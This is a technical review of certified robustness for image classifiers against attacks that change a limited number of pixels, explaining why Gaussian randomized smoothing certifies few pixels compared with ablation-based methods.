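# Certified robustness to attacks that change k input values, and why Gaussian smoothing handles them poorly

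## The attacker who may change k pixels, and what a certificate promises

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier give a wrong answer. They call the changed image an adversarial example. Some defences train the classifier on known attacks. Certified robustness aims for a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof for each image that no change of a stated kind can alter the classifier's answer.

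Most of this research deals with faint alterations that may cover the whole image. Sparse alterations affect very few pixels but may change them completely. A sticker on a road sign does this, and so do broken pixels on an LED screen, as Zhong and Liu note in *Sparse-PGD* (2024). An attacker who swaps two or three words in a sentence to fool a text classifier faces a similar limit.

### The sparse budget

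The attacker may change at most k pixels, where k is a whole number called the sparse budget. Many papers call it an ℓ0 budget, after a measure that *FocusBranch* (2026) defines as the number of changed coordinates, regardless of how much each one changes. The attacker looks at the image, chooses which pixels to change and gives each a new value. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which the attacker also knows everything about the classifier.

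A grey image has five pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.0, 0.7), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the attacker may change up to k = 2 of them. There are ten ways to choose the two pixels. For each choice, the other three pixels stay fixed while the chosen two can take any value from 0 to 1, so the resulting images form a flat square inside the five-dimensional cube of all images. The attacker can reach every point on these ten squares and no others. If k = 5, the attacker can replace the whole image, so only a classifier that gives every image the same answer could have a certificate.

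*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the allowed set in general as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of k pixels. The number of pieces grows very fast with k. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 32 × 32 colour pictures, has about 5 × 10⁴¹ of them for k = 20.

The union is also not convex, meaning that a point between two allowed images may not be allowed. In the five-pixel image, the attacker may change pixels 1 and 2 to reach (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.7), or pixels 3 and 4 to reach (0.2, 0.9, 0, 1, 0.7). The point halfway between those two images differs from the original in four pixels, which is more than the attacker may change. This is a problem because the usual tools for proving robustness work on convex sets. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen observe that the smallest box around the union is the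 entire input space. Enclosing the union in a box therefore does not help, since no useful classifier gives every input the same class.

### Pixels or channels, and other counting rules

A budget of 10 can mean 10 pixels or 10 individual values, depending on the paper. A colour image stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 values. Zhong and Liu count a pixel as changed if any of its channels changes. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) counts each channel value separately. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) equates 120 pixels with 360 values for one common training budget.

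A proof for k pixels also covers any k channel values, because k values lie in at most k pixels. But a proof for k channel values covers only a third as many whole pixels, rounded down, because each pixel has three channels. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) compares its method with a rival one on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The rival's certificates were measured in channels, and their median was 1, which covers one colour channel of one pixel but not a whole pixel.

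Papers also differ on which values the attacker may give the changed pixels. Image values have a natural range, usually scaled from 0 to 1, and most work on images keeps the attacker inside it. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) drops the range and allows any real number. This matters a great deal for Gaussian noise, because an unlimited change to a single pixel has unlimited Euclidean length. The paper also reports that the guarantees of two earlier defences vanish as the bound on pixel values loosens. One of these is Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation, which hides most pixels from the classifier. That result is hard to reconcile with the ablation proof, which uses only the positions of the changed pixels and holds for any set of values.

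The attacker may be free to change any k pixels, or only k pixels that form a block, such as a sticker. A certificate against changes to any k pixels also covers every block of k pixels, but a certificate against blocks does not necessarily hold when the pixels are scattered.

### Compared with limits on length and on the largest change

Most of the literature uses one of two other limits. An ℓ∞ attacker may alter every value in the image, but none by more than a fixed amount. An ℓ2 attacker must keep the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) within a fixed limit. Zhong and colleagues list the usual CIFAR-10 settings as 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.

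With the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can shift all 3,072 values by about 3% of their range. With the ℓ2 budget, the attacker can shift all of them by about 0.9%, or a single one by half its range. Neither budget is large enough to change one greyscale pixel from black to white. That change has size 1 in both norms, which is twice the ℓ2 budget and about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget, but it uses only one of the sparse attacker's k pixels. So a proof at these standard settings doesn't cover even one full pixel change. A Euclidean guarantee with a much larger radius does cover a few, which is why Gaussian noise is relevant here.

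### The smoothing recipe

Randomized smoothing builds a classifier that comes with a certificate. It starts from a base classifier, a model trained to classify randomized copies of images. The randomization may add noise, replace pixel values or hide pixels. The smoothed classifier takes an image, makes many randomized copies, runs the base classifier on each and returns the most frequent answer. The top-class probability p is the probability that the base classifier gives that answer on one randomized copy.

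The certificate rests on overlap. Let x be the original image and x′ any image the attacker can reach from it. Randomizing x gives one probability distribution over copies and randomizing x′ gives another. Suppose the two share all but a fraction Δ of their probability. On the shared part the base classifier sees the same copies and gives the same answers. On the rest it may behave as badly as possible, but that moves the probability of any class c by at most Δ:

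|p_c(x′) − p_c(x)| ≤ Δ

If p − Δ is above one half, the winning class keeps its majority at x′. If the same Δ holds for every x′ within k pixel changes, the answer is certified at budget k. The same logic applies to Gaussian noise, but the bound must also depend on p, and the certificate is a Euclidean length R.

The argument doesn't depend on the base classifier's internals, so it applies to networks of any size. Heavier randomization increases the overlap and shrinks Δ, but it also destroys information that the base classifier needs, which lowers p.

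Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from samples. Levine and Feizi, who borrow the procedure from earlier work on Gaussian noise, use 1,000 randomized copies to pick the likely winner and then a fresh 10,000 to find a lower confidence bound on p, with a permitted error rate α of 5%. Suppose 9,200 of the 10,000 copies get the winning answer. The observed share is 0.92, and the lower bound is about 0.915. If changing k pixels can move the probability by at most 0.30, the probability stays at or above 0.615, which is more than one half, so the certificate holds. If the change can be as large as 0.45, the bound drops to 0.465 and there is no certificate at that k.

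Even when all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/10,000), or about 0.9997, and the certificate can't be calculated from a larger value. The sampling ceiling is the largest certificate that a given number of samples can yield, which occurs when every copy gets the same answer.

A slightly different test requires the winner's probability minus Δ to exceed the runner-up's probability plus Δ. The winner no longer needs half the votes, but the test needs confidence bounds for all classes at once. Levine and Feizi warn that this can increase the estimation error when there are many classes, and they use the simpler test in their experiments.

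The proof can fail because of an unlucky sample, with probability up to α. It also applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many copies, while a classifier in use samples a finite number. To keep errors rare, the smoothed classifier abstains (returns no class) when the sampled votes for the leading classes are too close to tell apart. The proof shows only that the answer is constant, and checking whether it is correct requires a labelled test set.

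### Scoring a certified classifier

Five made-up test images are enough to define the usual measures.

| Image | Answer of the smoothed classifier | Largest k with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 9 |
| B | correct | 4 |
| C | correct | 2 |
| D | wrong | 6 |
| E | abstains | none |

Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs classified correctly. An abstention counts as a failure, so standard accuracy here is three out of five, or 60%. Certified accuracy at k is the share classified correctly with a proof that no change to k pixels alters the answer. It is 60% at k = 2, 40% at k = 3 and 4, 20% from k = 5 to 9, and zero beyond that. Image D doesn't count toward certified accuracy at any k because its certified answer is wrong.

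The median certified budget is the largest k at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. Here it is 2, and leaving out the failures would double it to 4. Similarly, for one ImageNet model, Levine and Feizi report a median of 16 pixels over all test images and 33 over the correctly classified ones. A classifier with standard accuracy below 50% has no median certified budget, however stable its correct answers are.

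### What attacks show

A successful attack finds an image within budget k that the classifier gets wrong. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on true robustness, while certificates give a lower bound. A failed attack does not prove that the classifier is robust, because a better attack may succeed.

The early result that drew attention to sparse changes used k = 1. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) showed in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* that changing one pixel could fool classifiers on 68.36% of test images in Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10 and on 16.04% of ImageNet test images. The 68.36% figure somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because success rates on the original CIFAR-10 data were 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% for three networks, according to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023).

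Later attacks break nearly everything by changing only a few pixels. For an undefended ImageNet network, Cinà and colleagues found that the smallest sufficient change had a median of 5 channel values out of roughly 150,000. Images that the network already gets wrong count as zero changes, which lowers such medians. The strongest recent results come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which introduces an attack called GRS. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that five models still classify correctly after an attack by GRS or a close variant.

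| CIFAR-10 model | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.0 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 45.2 | 22.5 | 4.6 |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 59.6 | 32.1 | 6.4 |
| Trained against sparse attacks (sAT) | 71.2 | 57.3 | 34.8 |
| Trained against sparse attacks (sTRADES) | not reported | not reported | 58.0 |

Changing ten pixels, about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, is enough to break the undefended model on practically every test image. Training against faint changes across the whole image gives some resistance at k = 5 and very little at k = 20. On ImageNet, the GRS attack reduces an undefended network's accuracy to 17.2% at k = 20 and 3.3% at k = 50 (about a thousandth of the image's pixels). The most resistant of the four ℓ∞-trained ImageNet models in that comparison keeps 26.4% accuracy at k = 50 and 14.5% at k = 100.

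Zhong and Liu produced the models in the last two rows of the table by adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the model to classify the attacked images correctly. The better model, sTRADES, uses a loss that balances accuracy on attacked and unattacked images. Its standard accuracy is 89.8%, against 93.9% for an undefended network, and its accuracy at k = 20 is 61.7% under sparse-AutoAttack, their combination of three attacks. The approach also works on larger images. On traffic signs at k = 600, training with their attack raises accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 85.4%, with standard accuracy almost unchanged at 99.8%. Zhong and colleagues later raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at k = 20 by 3.8 points to 65.5%, but standard accuracy fell by 7.6 points to 82.2%.

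None of these figures is a guarantee, and stronger attacks have lowered some of them. Zhong and Liu tested one model trained with an older sparse attack. At k = 20, its accuracy was 61.1% against that attack but 4.5% against sparse-AutoAttack. The sTRADES model's accuracy has fallen far less. On the test images in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, it is 61.3% against sparse-AutoAttack, 58.0% against GRS and 56.3% against the two together. The 65.5% model was not tested with GRS in that paper, and its true robustness is probably also lower than 65.5%.

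Levine and Feizi measured both limits for one classifier on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Its median certified budget was 8 pixels. On a sample of 275 images, the attack they tried needed a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an undefended network. The true median should therefore lie between 8 and 31. The upper figure is probably too high, because the attack could only query the classifier, without using its gradients.

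## How a Gaussian certificate translates into a number of pixels

The best-known version of smoothing adds independent noise to every value in the image, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the certificate for this noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Later work has changed the networks and how σ is chosen but has mostly kept the certificate's formula. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) both still use it. The formula certifies a Euclidean length, which must be converted into a number of pixels before it applies to an attacker who changes k pixels.

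### From a share of votes to a length

The formula needs one function from statistics. Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below t. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ goes the other way, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the draws falls. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.99865) is 3. If the base classifier gives the winning answer with probability p on noisy copies of the image, the certified ℓ2 radius is

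R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

and no change shorter than R alters the smoothed classifier's answer.

We know only that the base classifier gives the winning answer on a share p of the noisy copies of the original image, so the proof considers the worst classifier that fits this fact. Suppose the attacker moves the image by a change δ of length L. The cloud of noisy copies moves with the image and keeps its shape. The classifier that does worst on the shifted cloud gives the winning answer at points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the shifted one. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities at a point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, so this classifier divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It gives the winning answer on the near side and some other answer on the far side. Cohen and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result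 about statistical tests, to show that no other classifier with the same p does worse.

What remains is a problem in one dimension. Along the direction of δ the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so a half-space that captures a share p of the original cloud must have its boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. The attack moves the centre of the cloud a distance L towards that boundary, and the winning answer's probability becomes

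Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ)

The winner's guaranteed share of the votes stays above one half exactly as long as the length L of the change is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.977, for example, this limit is 1. After a change of length 0.75, the winner still has at least 69% of the votes, but after a change of length 1.25 it may have only 31%.

The simpler overlap bound, which subtracts the same Δ from p whatever p is, would do much worse here. Two Gaussian distributions share half their probability when their centres are 1.35σ apart, so that bound could never certify a longer change, even with p = 1. With the half-space argument, R grows without limit as p approaches 1.

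Cohen and colleagues also prove a version that uses the runner-up's probability q, with R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). In their experiments they set q to its largest possible value, 1 − p, which gives the shorter formula. This loses little, because the votes that don't go to the winner mostly go to a single other class. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the longer formula can certify some images on which the winner has less than half the votes. But the standard way to get the bounds it needs divides the permitted error rate α by the number of classes, which is 1,000 on ImageNet.

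### From a length to a number of pixels

A grey pixel has a value between 0 and 1, so an attacker can change it by at most 1. If the attacker changes k grey pixels, the squared changes add up to at most k, and the total change has Euclidean length at most √k. A colour pixel has three such values, so changing k colour pixels gives a length of at most √(3k). A certified radius R therefore covers every k below R² for grey images and every k below R²/3 for colour images. For example, R = 2.5 covers up to 6 grey pixels or 2 colour pixels.

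These changes are large by the standards of the literature on Gaussian smoothing. Cohen and colleagues note that on images with 256 brightness levels, a radius of 1.0 covers a shift of one value by 255 levels, ten values by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. A sparse attacker who changes ten values can shift each by 255, which takes a radius of 3.16 to cover. Even one colour pixel, which has three values, takes a radius above 1.73. Sun and colleagues, who choose a separate σ for each image, highlight gains at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on ImageNet, all too small to cover one colour pixel.

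The conversion works only if the values have a limited range. Without a limit, as in the setting of Beliaev and colleagues, the Gaussian certificate doesn't cover even one changed feature. Some data, such as sensor readings or sums of money, may have no natural maximum. Rescaling the data doesn't help unless something also forces the attacker's values into the new range, for example by clipping every input before adding the noise.

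### How much the conversion loses

Proving robustness to sparse changes directly, instead of through Euclidean length, gives almost no increase in k for the same p. This is true even though a ball of radius R contains mostly changes that are spread over the whole image, which the sparse attacker can't make. Gaussian noise is distributed the same way in every direction, so a sparse change of length L is exactly as dangerous in the worst case as a spread-out change of the same length.

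Suppose five pixels of a greyscale image are black (0) and an attacker turns them all white (1). The bad base classifier adds up the noisy values of those five pixels, ignores the rest of the image, and gives the winning answer if the sum is below a threshold. With σ = 1, a threshold of 4.47 gives p = 0.977 and R of about 2. The attack raises the average sum by 5, which lowers the winning answer's share from 97.7% to 41%. A proof that uses only p can't rule this classifier out, so it can't certify five pixels. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every change longer than R, some base classifier with the same p fails, so the provably safe changes form exactly a ball of radius R. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, note that the certificate therefore remains tight when converted to a number of changed values.

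Using the image's actual pixel values can slightly increase the number of pixels certified. The general rule assumes that each changed pixel moves by 1, but only a pixel that starts at 0 or 1 can move that far. A pixel with value x can move by at most the larger of x and 1 − x, which is never less than one half. The longest possible change to k pixels comes from the k pixels that can move furthest. In the five-pixel image (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.0, 0.7), the pixels can move by at most 0.8, 0.9, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.7. Changing three pixels therefore gives a length of at most √(1.0² + 0.9² + 0.8²), or 1.57, where the general rule assumes 1.73. A radius of 1.6 then certifies three pixels instead of two.

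In the extreme case of an image that is mid-grey all over, each pixel can change by only half as much as the general rule assumes, so the certified k rises fourfold before rounding down. Most images gain far less because the attacker can pick the pixels that allow the largest changes. If an image has k pixels that are fully black or white, there is no gain at that k. The handwritten digits in MNIST have black backgrounds, so they gain nothing at any k of practical interest. Once the proof uses the largest change each pixel allows, p alone cannot give a larger certified k, because the half-space construction applies to the longest change the attacker can make.

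Certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about the base classifier than p. Real networks are not half-spaces, so they can be more robust than the certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere, yet the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero. Lee and colleagues measured the gap on MNIST digits reduced to pure black and white, using a network trained to classify noisy images after each pixel is rounded back to black or white. The Gaussian formula certified 83.0% of test images against changes to one pixel and 55.7% against changes to two. When the researchers tried every possible change, they found that the true figures were 95.4% and 92.6%. Part of the difference comes from the rounding step, which the Gaussian formula ignores.

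Delattre and colleagues derive a larger radius from a different kind of extra knowledge, a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change as its input moves (its Lipschitz constant). A usable limit is hard to get, because computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard and bounds that are quick to compute can be very loose. The plain formula works for any network without this analysis.

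### The sampling ceiling

On paper, R can be as large as one likes if p is close enough to 1. But the lower bound that n samples give on p never exceeds α^(1/n), so the sampling ceiling is

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

Cohen and colleagues use 100,000 samples and an error rate α of 0.1%, so the bound on p is at most 0.99993 and the certified radius is at most 3.81σ. At σ = 1, this covers up to 14 grey pixels or four colour pixels. Four colour pixels need a radius above √12 ≈ 3.46, and five need one above √15 ≈ 3.87. At σ = 0.5, the limit is three grey pixels or one colour pixel. At σ = 0.25, the radius is too small to cover even one pixel, grey or colour.

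More samples raise the ceiling very slowly. The table gives the requirements for k colour pixels at σ = 1, with α still at 0.1%. The last column assumes that every copy gets the winning answer.

| Colour pixels k | Length √(3k) | p must exceed | Samples needed, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.958 | about 160 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 0.9928 | about 960 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.99865 | about 5,100 |
| 4 | 3.46 | 0.99973 | about 26,000 |
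| 5 | 3.87 | 0.99995 | about 128,500 |
| 10 | 5.48 | 0.99999998 | about 320 million |

Certifying each additional pixel takes nearly five times as many samples because the normal distribution has a thin tail. The share of noise that is allowed to cause a wrong answer shrinks roughly like e^(−3k/2), and the sample must be large enough to show that the true share is that small. Using a million samples per image, ten times the usual number, would raise the limit at σ = 1 only from four colour pixels to six.

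Computing time makes this a hard limit. With 100,000 samples, certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, 320 million samples would take about four days per image, and a single wrong answer among them would make the certification fail. Sampling is slow even at ordinary radii, and *RRISE* (2026) describes it as the obstacle to using certificates where answers have to come quickly.

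Because the radius grows slowly with the number of samples, using fewer samples saves time without shortening the radius much. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using ten to a hundred times fewer samples commonly shortens the radius by only about 20%. The loss is larger for sparse attacks because k depends on the square of R, so a radius that is 20% shorter certifies 36% fewer pixels.

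Using the runner-up's probability in the formula doesn't raise the ceiling. On ImageNet, dividing α by 1,000 classes lowers the best possible result from 3.81σ to about 3.64σ. Delattre and colleagues reduce this loss by merging the rare classes, so that they need bounds for only a few groups. Even without the loss, the ceiling would be 3.81σ, because the samples limit how tightly the runner-up's probability can be bounded.

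The ceiling is visible in experiments. In another test on black-and-white MNIST digits, Lee and colleagues trained a network with ordinary Gaussian noise and certified it with 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. Certified accuracy was 88.4% at one pixel, 46.4% at three, 7.8% at five and exactly zero at six. Their settings imply a noise level of about 0.59, which limits the certified radius to 2.26. That is enough for five pixels, which need a radius of 2.24, but not for six, which need 2.45.

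### Gaussian noise against its rivals

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, compared Gaussian noise with two methods designed for sparse attacks. The discrete noise of Lee and colleagues replaces a random selection of values with other random values, and the randomized ablation of Levine and Feizi hides most of the pixels. Jia and colleagues certified 500 test images from each dataset, with 100,000 samples per image and α at 0.1%. For Gaussian noise they tried σ = 0.1, 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The table gives certified accuracy in percent when the attacker may change k whole colour pixels. (In the paper's title, k is the number of answers, not pixels.)

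| Dataset and method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 11.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, discrete noise | 18.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ablation | 70.4 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 61.0 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 22.6 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, discrete noise | 33.8 | 19.6 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet, ablation | 60.2 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 58.6 |

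Ablation certifies about five times as many images at five pixels as Gaussian noise does at one pixel on CIFAR-10, and 2.6 times as many on ImageNet. The comparison slightly favours the noise methods, because Jia and colleagues picked the best noise level separately for each k, whereas the ablation figures for each dataset come from a single setting. Gaussian noise certifies fewer than half of the images at one pixel on both datasets, so its median certified budget is 0 at best.

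The paper incorrectly gives the radius required for r pixels as √3·r, with only the 3 under the root. Its results fit √(3r) instead. Under the printed formula, three pixels would need a radius of 5.2, far above the ceiling for every σ tested, and the Gaussian figures would have to be zero from three pixels on. On ImageNet they are 12.0% at three pixels and 8.8% at four. These figures also agree with earlier measurements. For σ = 1 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report 15% at a radius of 2.5 and 12% at 3.0, close to the lengths for two and three colour pixels. Lee and colleagues, who count single channel values, found 22.6% at three values and 15.4% at six, which have the same lengths as one and two whole pixels.

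The two zeros at five pixels have different causes. On ImageNet, 44 of the 500 images have a certificate at four pixels and none do at five, a sudden drop caused by the sampling ceiling. With 100,000 samples, only σ = 1 can certify more than one colour pixel, and its ceiling is just below the radius needed for five. The zero therefore doesn't mean that changing five pixels would fool the classifier on every image. A larger σ would move the drop to a higher k, but the extra noise would make the images harder to classify.

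On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy falls to zero at four pixels because of the base classifier, although the ceiling would still allow a certificate there. To certify four pixels, the classifier must get no more than 11 of an image's 100,000 noisy copies wrong, and it did not do this for any of the 500 images. By comparison, with the settings that Jia and colleagues used, ablation at five pixels needs p to be above about 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on ImageNet.

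Their results for a weaker guarantee support this explanation of the zero on ImageNet. The weaker guarantee is that the correct class stays among the smoothed classifier's three most frequent answers. A class with more than a quarter of the votes is always among the top three, so the attacker has to push its share much lower, and the ceiling rises above 4σ. With this guarantee, Gaussian noise certifies 9.0% of the ImageNet images at five pixels, while ablation certifies 69.2%.

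The Gaussian networks in this comparison date from 2019, and newer ones classify noisy images better. Many systems now first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network built to turn noise into images, as Sun and colleagues do. Better base classifiers could raise the Gaussian figures for one to four pixels. They can't raise the figure for five pixels above zero at σ = 1 with 100,000 samples, because the ceiling already assumes a base classifier that never makes a mistake.

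## Why the noise must grow with k, and what that costs

The obvious way to certify more pixels is to add more noise. An attacker who changes k colour pixels can make a change of length √(3k), and the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) has to exceed that length. Solving for the noise level gives

σ > √(3k) / Φ⁻¹(p)

The table shows the smallest σ that works, rounded up, for three base classifiers. The first gives the winning answer on 90% of noisy copies and the second on 99%. The third reaches the sampling ceiling for 100,000 copies at α = 0.1%.

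| Colour pixels k | σ if p = 0.9 | σ if p = 0.99 | σ if all 100,000 copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 3.03 | 1.67 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 5.41 | 2.98 | 1.82 |
| 50 | 9.56 | 5.27 | 3.22 |

The noise grows with the square root of k, so certifying four times as many pixels requires twice the noise. For greyscale images, every figure is smaller by a factor of 1.73.

Even the noise for one colour pixel is large compared with the range of the image values. Suppose a program has to guess from a single noisy value whether the original was black (0) or white (1). Its best rule is to guess white whenever the noisy value is above one half, which is right with probability Φ(1/(2σ)). That is 75% at σ = 0.75, 62% at 1.67, 57% at 2.98 and 54% at 5.27.

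A classifier can do much better by averaging neighbouring values. Averaging n values divides the noise by √n, but it loses detail. At σ = 3, averaging over blocks of 6 × 6 pixels reduces the noise to 0.5. This leaves roughly 5 × 5 blocks in a CIFAR-10 image and about 37 × 37 in a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, which is more than the 32 × 32 pixels of an original CIFAR-10 image.

### Covering k pixels means covering the whole image

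Gaussian noise is expensive here because the certificate covers far more than the sparse attacker can do. A colour image with d pixels has 3d values. Shifting every value by an amount t is a change of length t√(3d). A certificate for k colour pixels covers all changes of length up to √(3k), so it also covers this shift whenever

t ≤ √(k/d)

The certificate covers every shift, uniform or not, that moves no value by more than t. These are exactly the shifts an ℓ∞ attacker can make. The table gives t for two image sizes.

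| Colour pixels k | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | ImageNet (224 × 224) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0/255 | 1.1/255 |
| 5 | 17.8/255 | 2.5/255 |
| 16 | 31.9/255 | 4.6/255 |
| 50 | 56.3/255 | 8.0/255 |

On ImageNet, a Gaussian certificate that covers any change to 16 pixels also covers intermediate changes, such as changing 64 pixels by half their range or 1,600 pixels by a tenth of it. An attacker limited to 16 pixels can't make either of these changes.

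If a Gaussian-smoothed classifier certifies a CIFAR-10 image against changes to one colour pixel, it is therefore also robust on that image to ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, the standard setting and one of the most heavily studied problems in the field. The share of images it certifies at one pixel cannot exceed the share on which it is robust at 8/255, so results on the ℓ∞ problem indicate how many images one can reasonably expect it to certify.

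*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every defended classifier against the same four attacks. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the most robust has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack. In tests by Jia and colleagues, Gaussian noise certified 11.8% of images at one colour pixel. Part of this gap exists because surviving known attacks is easier than proving that no attack can succeed. Still, a Gaussian classifier that certified one pixel on more than 75.28% of CIFAR-10 images would beat the survey's best model on the ℓ∞ problem, and its robustness would be proven. To certify five pixels, it would have to withstand changes more than twice as large as the standard ℓ∞ ones.

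Levine and Feizi reached a median certified budget of 16 pixels on ImageNet by hiding pixels. A Gaussian-smoothed classifier with the same median would need a proof at 4.6/255, the change that 16 pixels imply, for half of all images. The survey's 30 ImageNet models fall short of half on average, even at 4/255 and without any proof. Their accuracy averages 46.69% under attack, and their standard accuracy 73.12%. The best model may reach about 64% under attack, but that figure comes from chart captions that contradict the survey's text on CIFAR-10. A Gaussian-smoothed classifier with a 16-pixel median may still be possible, but it would have to solve a much harder problem than defending against the sparse attacker.

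For the ℓ∞ problem, proven robustness is lower than the robustness measured by attacks because the networks that resist attacks best are hard to certify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes two training methods. Adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks well, but verification programs can rarely prove them robust. Certified training minimises a computed upper bound on the worst-case error, which makes proofs easier but often lowers standard accuracy.

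*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best certified results at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 come from networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this design to networks with billions of parameters. Its proofs are deterministic, so they need no random samples and have no error rate α. For someone who wants the extra ℓ∞ protection that comes with a Gaussian pixel certificate, these networks are a better way to get it than Gaussian noise with σ near 0.75.

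### How standard accuracy falls as σ rises

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues measured how much the noise lowers accuracy on unattacked images, using networks they had trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at σ = 1.0. Later systems that put a denoiser, usually a diffusion model, in front of the classifier recover much of the lost accuracy at moderate noise levels.

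The table gives standard accuracy, in percent, from two papers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025) tested noise levels up to 1.0, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu et al., 2025) tested levels up to 2.0. For the second paper, the table shows the best of the six variants compared at each noise level.

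| σ | CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet, Shpilevskiy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | 77 | 67 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 66 | 57 | 79 | – |
| 1.0 | 47 | 44 | 68 | 70.0 |
| 1.5 | – | – | – | 60.0 |
| 2.0 | – | – | – | 48.0 |

The classifier that Shpilevskiy and colleagues used gets 88.6% of ImageNet validation images right without noise. Their best variant loses almost 19 percentage points at σ = 1.0, the noise level for about two colour pixels at p = 0.99, and more than 40 at σ = 2.0.

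These figures count an answer as correct if the right class is the most frequent one. A certificate under the usual rule also needs a proven majority, which fewer images have. The share of images with both a correct answer and a proven majority was at best 62.0% at σ = 1.0, 46.8% at 1.5 and 32.0% at 2.0. The gap between the two measures is widest under heavy noise, where votes tend to scatter over several similar classes. The 2019 figures already meet the majority requirement, so the comparable improvement at σ = 1.0 is from 44% to 62.0%.

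The majority figures also limit certified accuracy at every k, because an image without a proven majority has no certificate. At σ = 2.0 with 100,000 samples, a perfect base classifier could certify 19 colour pixels. The best variant that Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested at that noise level could certify at most 32.0% of images, even at k = 1, so it has no median certified budget. No variant at σ = 1.5 has one either. Certifying five colour pixels at p = 0.99 requires a σ between 1.5 and 2.0, and certifying sixteen requires about 3, which is higher than any σ these studies tested.

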